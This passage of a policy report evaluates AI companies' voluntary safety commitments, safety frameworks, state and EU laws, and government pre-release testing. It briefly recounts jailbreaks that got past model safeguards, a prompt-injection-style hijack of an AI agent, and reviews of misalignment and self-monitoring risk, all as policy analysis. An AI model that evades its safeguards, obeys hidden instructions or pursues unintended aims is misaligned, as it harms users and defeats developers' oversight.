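The study measures how much of the list a company could show it was doing at the end of 2024. It has no earlier scores for comparison, and large AI developers were already testing models and publishing reports before July 2023, so these figures don't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report what they changed, for instance six months after making a promise.

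### What public documents leave out

Except in the sixth commitment, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so a company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero because the researchers found no document. Security teams also have a good reason not to publish details of their defenses, because those details could help attackers. The low score for weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected.

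Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, so the others could have disclosed something without helping thieves. That is fair, though the disclosures that earned points were fairly general. Anthropic, for example, got its point for an insider-threat programme because its safety policy indicated that it had one.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company can describe a practice it follows badly or not at all. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the July announcement, repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The rubric gives a company the point for internal testing whether it tests for a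 week or six months, and the researchers' rules also excluded press reports.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with including them. OpenAI may have changed the programme in between, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have read its terms differently.

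These blind spots matter most for security. Users and researchers can notice if a company stops marking its AI-generated images, but if it lets too many employees copy its model weights, outsiders may not learn of it until after a theft, if at all. A company with lax security and a well-written policy would outscore one with excellent security and no policy. Wang and colleagues recommend more public reporting, which would help with most of the commitments but not much with security. The nuclear industry and TSA both deal with this problem by letting an inspector see what the public cannot, but the 2023 commitments did not provide for inspectors.

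### The case for the commitments

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". His officials mostly defended them as a start. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as an "important bridge to government action" and announced a forthcoming executive order. Several people told Transformer that a voluntary scheme was faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers test ideas before writing them into law. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, said the commitments had become a foundation for work with governments around the world.

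In a January 2025 email answering a request for a progress report, Amazon said it had tested its new Nova models extensively and had worked with other firms on testing for weapons risks and deception (Schrantz, 2025). Wang and colleagues had found no evidence of outside testing at Amazon. The email may describe testing that Amazon had not yet made public, or it may refer only to help with designing tests. Amazon also cited a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate may be weak evidence of safer practice, because certifying management systems had no detectable effect on emissions from chemical plants.

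Google's reply went through the commitments one by one. On testing, Google listed a $10 million fund for independent safety research that it had created with other Forum members and philanthropists. On weights, it wrote that it trained and stored its models on its own infrastructure, under its general security framework. On information sharing, it listed tools contributed to a public research project, work on a safety benchmark and a competition for finding harmful images. These are useful, but none involves telling a government anything about a dangerous model that the public doesn't know. Wang and colleagues gave a point for that only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models.

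The argument that the commitments were a useful trial run is fairly strong. They named dangers such as bioweapons and self-replication in a document that both companies and officials accepted, and they may have sped up the creation of the Forum. When the White House sought promises about sexual deepfakes in 2024, it assigned companies tasks according to their products, which Wang and colleagues consider an improvement.

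The defence of the commitments as a "bridge" depended on binding rules following them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI was still asking Congress to pass a law.

### A similar promise about elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies promised to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Like the White House list, their accord had eight commitments and no auditor. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, checked the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It looked at three chances companies had to report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and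 a request from the center itself.

About 85% of the companies responded to Warner, fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three sources, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average. This is higher than Wang and colleagues' 52%, but it is a looser measure, since a company could address a commitment with a vague statement. X, for instance, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did.

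The Brennan Center accepted every company claim as true, while Wang and colleagues required evidence of specific actions. Both relied on what companies disclosed, and neither had access to internal information. In the election case, disclosing nothing was itself a failure, because the companies had promised to be transparent with the public. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 65.5% of the lowest ratings went to companies that had not filed a report.

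The accord lasted beyond the elections it was written for. In a March 2026 letter to Adobe's chief executive about the coming midterm elections, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called such voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also counted them among the few meaningful defences against manipulated media.

### After the change of administration

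Wang and colleagues note that Trump's revocation of the executive order did not cancel the 2023 commitments. No federal regulation had replaced them, so by their own terms they should still have been in effect. But the administration that had asked for them had left office, and nobody was responsible for reminding the companies of them.

In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic appeared to have given no notice and had left up separate Biden-era promises about sexual images. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the 2023 commitments, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*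 (2025).

Anthropic was an unlikely company to cause this confusion, since it had the second-highest score in the study and Wang and colleagues praised it for keeping a web page that matched each of its promises to what it had done. If Clark was right, the deletion changed nothing about its conduct. But the change came to light only because a watchdog spotted it, and a founder's statement was the only evidence that the promise still stood. A company that abandoned the commitments would have faced few consequences, and outsiders would have struggled to tell that it had done so.

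Anthropic still publishes an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments. In its July 2026 update, the company links its testing, security and reporting to several later promises, including those AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

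## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

Under the 2023 commitments, a company could get an alarming test result and release the model anyway. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to hold a model back if they could not make it safe enough. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to 20.

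In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to decide at what point a severe risk, such as help with a biological weapon, would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and to explain how it planned to keep its models below that point. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary, a company that could not do this would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would set all this out in a safety framework and publish the details before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

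A company that kept this promise might have to give up a product, which nobody had asked of it in 2023. But each company chose its own limit, ran the tests and judged whether its safeguards were good enough, so one that set a very high limit could keep the promise without ever changing a decision. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

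### How a framework works

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI's policy shows the usual design. It sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while it is still building the model.

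The comparison with 2021 keeps the limit from rising every time a rival releases something more dangerous, as it would if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market.

Companies have acted on their limits. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices make such weapons. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous biology questions and some harmless ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors advertise their looser ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026.

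### Who published

On 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eight companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It noted that xAI's was only a draft. Magic and Naver had published theirs in 2024, and Cohere's came out at about the time of the summit, so roughly half of the 20 signatories met the deadline.

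By December 2025 Nvidia had become the twelfth signatory to publish a safety framework. METR still listed six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Any of them that has published since then did so at least ten months late. Inflection may have had little to write about, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff before it signed. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, did not sign them.

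Some of the published frameworks also leave out what the companies had promised to include. METR compared all twelve and found that nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all three, and Cohere's has none. The Seoul text let companies define their limits by something other than capability, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise. A framework with no conditions for stopping is harder to excuse, because stopping was the main thing the companies had agreed to do.

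### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by six researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They scored the same twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they published the wording they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

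Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria fall into four groups:

| Group | What a company should set out | Median score | "Peer ceiling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers exist, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it | 17% | 39% |
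| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on audits and nothing on security, and another scores nothing on audits and 60% on security. If the two criteria count equally, the companies average 40% and 30%, but a third company that copied the first's audits and the second's security would score 70%. For the actual frameworks, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. A company therefore cannot easily claim that a score in the teens is the best anyone could do, though adopting every leading practice at once might cost more than any company has been willing to pay.

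Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. An airline regulator can set a maximum acceptable chance of a fatal failure per flight hour, but the AI companies mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable". The companies tended to describe research they hoped to do on the danger of people losing control of a model, instead of safeguards they would apply. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk.

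Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier SaferAI proposal, and a different group might have chosen gentler criteria. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field this new. Like Wang and colleagues, they graded documents rather than conduct. The companies scored much lower than the 52% average on the 2023 commitments, but Wang and colleagues had graded them against a list they had agreed to, while SaferAI's criteria came from the practices of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents.

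### Two clauses

Vague wording does harm mainly by making it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. Two clauses that METR quotes illustrate the difference wording makes.

Magic, a small company that builds coding models, promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, with advice from experts, "prior to deploying frontier coding models". Under its policy, the promise takes effect once a Magic model gets more than half the answers right on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. An outsider could run a released model on those problems and, if it scored above half, ask to see the tests. If Magic had none, it would have broken its promise, regardless of how anyone defined "frontier".

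Amazon promised that when one of its models crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". If Amazon found that a model could help make a nerve agent, it might add a filter that stops half of the dangerous requests. Amazon could call that appropriate and a chemist could call it reckless, and the clause gives no standard for deciding between them. xAI's framework is weaker still, because it describes measures that the company "may utilize", and xAI could use none of them without breaking that commitment.

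Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording in most of the frameworks, including at the most important points. Companies say they "may consider" pausing development, and outsiders often cannot tell which executive would decide.

The companies can reasonably defend making imprecise promises. Nobody knew in 2023 which safeguards would work on 2026 models, so a precise promise might have bound a company to an obsolete filter. TSA dropped its fixed deadlines for pipeline operators for much the same reason. But TSA still approves each operator's plan, and the Seoul commitments have no such check on Amazon's judgement of what is appropriate.

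### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and added a clause saying it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

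The reasoning makes sense for a single decision. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 40%. A would-be attacker will use the rival's model. Relaxing OpenAI's filters to stop 60% would then add little danger and would spare thousands of honest chemists a refusal.

It makes less sense as a rule for a whole industry, because the least careful company would then help set everyone's standard. OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat, but they would still let OpenAI lower its standards most of the way to a careless rival's, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across companies.

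### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

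It isn't clear that Google broke a promise. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to be open about how they carry them out, but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Under the 2023 commitments, companies were to report on "significant" public releases, so Google could argue that an experimental release did not count. But people were already using the model, and calling it experimental would not have protected anyone if it had been dangerous. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right.

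### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced that unilateral promise with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take on its own and a more demanding one that it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and maintains a plan for future safety work. Big advances in capability need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses part of the board. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists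 three revisions of the policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, and five in 2026.

When the new version came out, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company's main reason for the change was that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. In his October reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy of showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and so pushing the others to improve, works much better when the company is at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility.

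This is the free-rider problem again. In Dawson and Segerson's example with the tighter pollution target, a firm that volunteers alone ends up no better off than if nobody had volunteered. Anthropic had in effect promised to be the lone volunteer, and it withdrew that promise when the others did not join. This was predictable in 2023, when the company made the promise. Mowshowitz complains that people had relied on it when making important decisions.

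Anthropic did more in the same months than the new text required. According to Amodei, it had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for defensive work. He estimated that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. The decision offers customers and governments some reassurance, but it does not commit Anthropic to doing the same next time.

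### METR reviews Anthropic's reports

Without a firm promise to stop, the Risk Reports became the main thing for outsiders to check. Anthropic published the first one in February 2026, and METR reviewed the part on the danger that AI models would automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was low. In May, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

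The second report, published in August, was 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap was a weakness in the filters, but disclosing it counts in favor of the reports, because many companies would have kept quiet.

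Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

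So the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. A model's lack of ability protects the public only until Anthropic builds a more capable one, which is its business. If the methods cannot detect a higher risk, a later report could use them and wrongly conclude that the risk is still low. Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

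The terms of the review were not ideal. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but it kept its conclusions. The published review is critical enough to suggest that Anthropic used its power sparingly here. But if a company does veto a review, the public may never hear that there was one.

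METR had much more access for its next review. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for this danger since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold that it wrote before it understood the problem, but the public can't tell whether the reasons are good or merely convenient unless an outsider can see the evidence.

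METR also published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that "we redacted a lot". He wrote that the company did not want to show others how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but METR did have the right to say whether they affected its findings.

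In October the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, partly to honour the accord it had just signed at the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they evaluate.

METR's position now somewhat resembles INPO's in the nuclear industry, with important differences. METR publishes its findings, while INPO keeps its ratings secret. INPO visits every operator, but a developer that dislikes METR's conclusions does not have to invite it back. INPO is backed by the NRC, while METR can only tell people what it found.

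### Turning the frameworks into law

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have tried to supply the missing legal backstop by requiring safety frameworks, which companies had invented for themselves.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December. The version the legislature passed was stricter than SB 53 and would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governor negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law.

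The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and supplying its framework to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
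|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company must do** | Publish limits it has chosen, and stop if it cannot stay below them | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Write a framework with measurable risk levels and follow it |
| **Can an outsider check?** | Only what the company publishes | The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments; the law protects whistleblowers | A new state office receives reports | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
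| **Who checks** | The company | The company first, then the attorney general | The company first, then the state | The company first, then the AI Office |
| **What follows a breach** | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who can leave** | Any company | No company the law covers | No company the law covers | Any signatory, though the Act still applies |
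| **In force** | May 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The American fines are small. California requires frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which is enough to change a decision about a release date.

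The European code is also stricter about what a framework must contain. One measure, quoted by METR, requires risk levels to be "measurable", with at least one level that the model has not yet reached. A company that wrote only that it would avoid "severe" risk would fall short. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but lets it decide how precise they are. The law does address unannounced changes, since a company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

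The first public test of California's law was a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Anthropic's deletion of its 2023 commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model inside the company. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

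Under SB 53, a court might have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, whereas before the law a dispute like this would have ended with a critical blog post. But the law penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking and was the first to interpret it. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had noted that it remained legally unclear what counts as a violation.

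A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which backed SB 53, accused Anthropic of being the first to do so. The company wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the compliance document is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both the document and the rewrite of the policy as a matter of flexibility. If other companies do the same, the state will be able to enforce only the more modest of each company's two frameworks.

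However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing fits the economists' prediction that companies will offer more when a law is likely, but the companies' models were also becoming more dangerous over the same months, which could also explain the changes.

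Congress could still override the state laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's model. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

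## Government testing of AI models by agreement

Under California's law, a developer still tests its own models, and the state reads summaries of the results. Federal testers examine the models directly, but only under voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

CAISI announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

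### What each side gets

The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, which hides whether it could. Without these refusals, testers can find out how much the model would help someone who got past the safeguards. They can test separately how hard the safeguards are to get past. They need both results because weak safeguards matter little on a model that cannot provide dangerous help.

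CAISI's staff work with evaluators from other agencies, who send feedback through a group of specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. They check whether a model will help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where a weapons scientist with a security clearance may recognise a dangerous answer that a company's own staff would miss.

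In return, the developer learns what the testers found and decides what to do about it. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". The administration has not disclosed the terms of the agreements or what it would do if testing produced an alarming result.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of advanced models that were still unreleased and others of models already released. NIST did not list the models or the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations changed anything. CAISI has been more open about companies that have no agreement with it. In September 2025 it published a detailed and unflattering comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones.

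Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, does similar work and often tests the same models. It has no power to block a release either.

### What the testing has changed

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published a joint report the following month. Testers had routinely got round the model's built-in safeguards. Releasing it was still defensible because Anthropic's own tests had put the model below the level at which its policy required stronger protection.

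Testing has led to fixes more often than to delays. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. Attackers who combined the flaws with hidden instructions to the agent could take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that its filters missed them. Anthropic then redesigned the filters, because similar tricks would still have worked if it had patched only that one.

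Both accounts come from the companies, which choose which findings to publish, but they are specific and neither is especially flattering to the company that gave it. They support the conclusion that government testers find real weaknesses and that developers fix at least some of them. They are not evidence that a developer would cancel a profitable release because CAISI asked it to.

The British institute has also expanded its testing beyond hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, includes sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

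### Project Glasswing

Anthropic imposed the best-known restriction of 2026 on itself when it held Claude Mythos back from general release. A preview of the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's own makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Criminals with the model could have used such flaws to break into banks and hospitals.

The selected partners who could use the model belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme that started in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and later grew to about 200. Its members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

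A short list of partners can protect many people, because when an operating system's maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. It does less for a hospital that depends on old software nobody updates. Anthropic chose the partners, and an organisation it left out had nowhere to appeal. Holding the model back also brought the company a lot of publicity for having one too dangerous to sell.

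In June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order of 2 June

Mythos alarmed the administration too, and prompted an executive order, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made government review mandatory. The White House then considered asking for up to 90 days' access to each model, while companies wanted 14. In May, Trump walked away from a version with the 90-day period after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned to warn that the measure would slow innovation. Trump signed an order with a 30-day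 limit on 2 June.

The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and protects electronic communications, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
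3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to partners, though many news reports described them as running up to the public release. If a company plans to give partners a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government's access would start no earlier than 1 September. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government a single day would still be taking part.

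The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This clause applies only to Section 3. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, and a third denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

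OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic praised it too. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government should be able to block dangerous releases.

### The government stops one model and delays another

The government blocked a release ten days later, using a power that the order had not changed. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, after the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. On 12 June the company received an export control directive, which normally restricts the technology that foreigners may receive. The directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's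 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, all of them could produce the same code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

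Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got only as far as what it calls the safety margin. It sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests, so that a trick that gets slightly past them still does not reach anything dangerous. Even so, the company trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

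This is the clearest public case of government pressure changing a frontier model after its release, but Amazon found the flaw, and the evidence that the change made anyone safer is thin. Nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play down the flaw. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published its directive. Nobody can therefore compare the government's account with Anthropic's. CAISI's reported verdict on the old safeguards makes the episode harder to explain, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the end of the controls. Either the department's testers had not persuaded it, or nobody had consulted them in time.

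According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That standard could cover almost anything an administration cares about, so safety testers could not determine whether a model meets it.

Pre-release testing did not protect Anthropic from a recall three days after launch, partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would give officials a reason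 to leave minor findings alone, but it would deserve more trust if Anthropic, which had just lost a product for more than two weeks, were not leading the drafting.

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had made such a request before an American model's release. A source told Axios that officials were reacting to the model's "Mythos-like" ability and wanted to be sure of its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had fallen below the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The model had found flaws and some building blocks of an attack on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not assembled a complete attack on its own.

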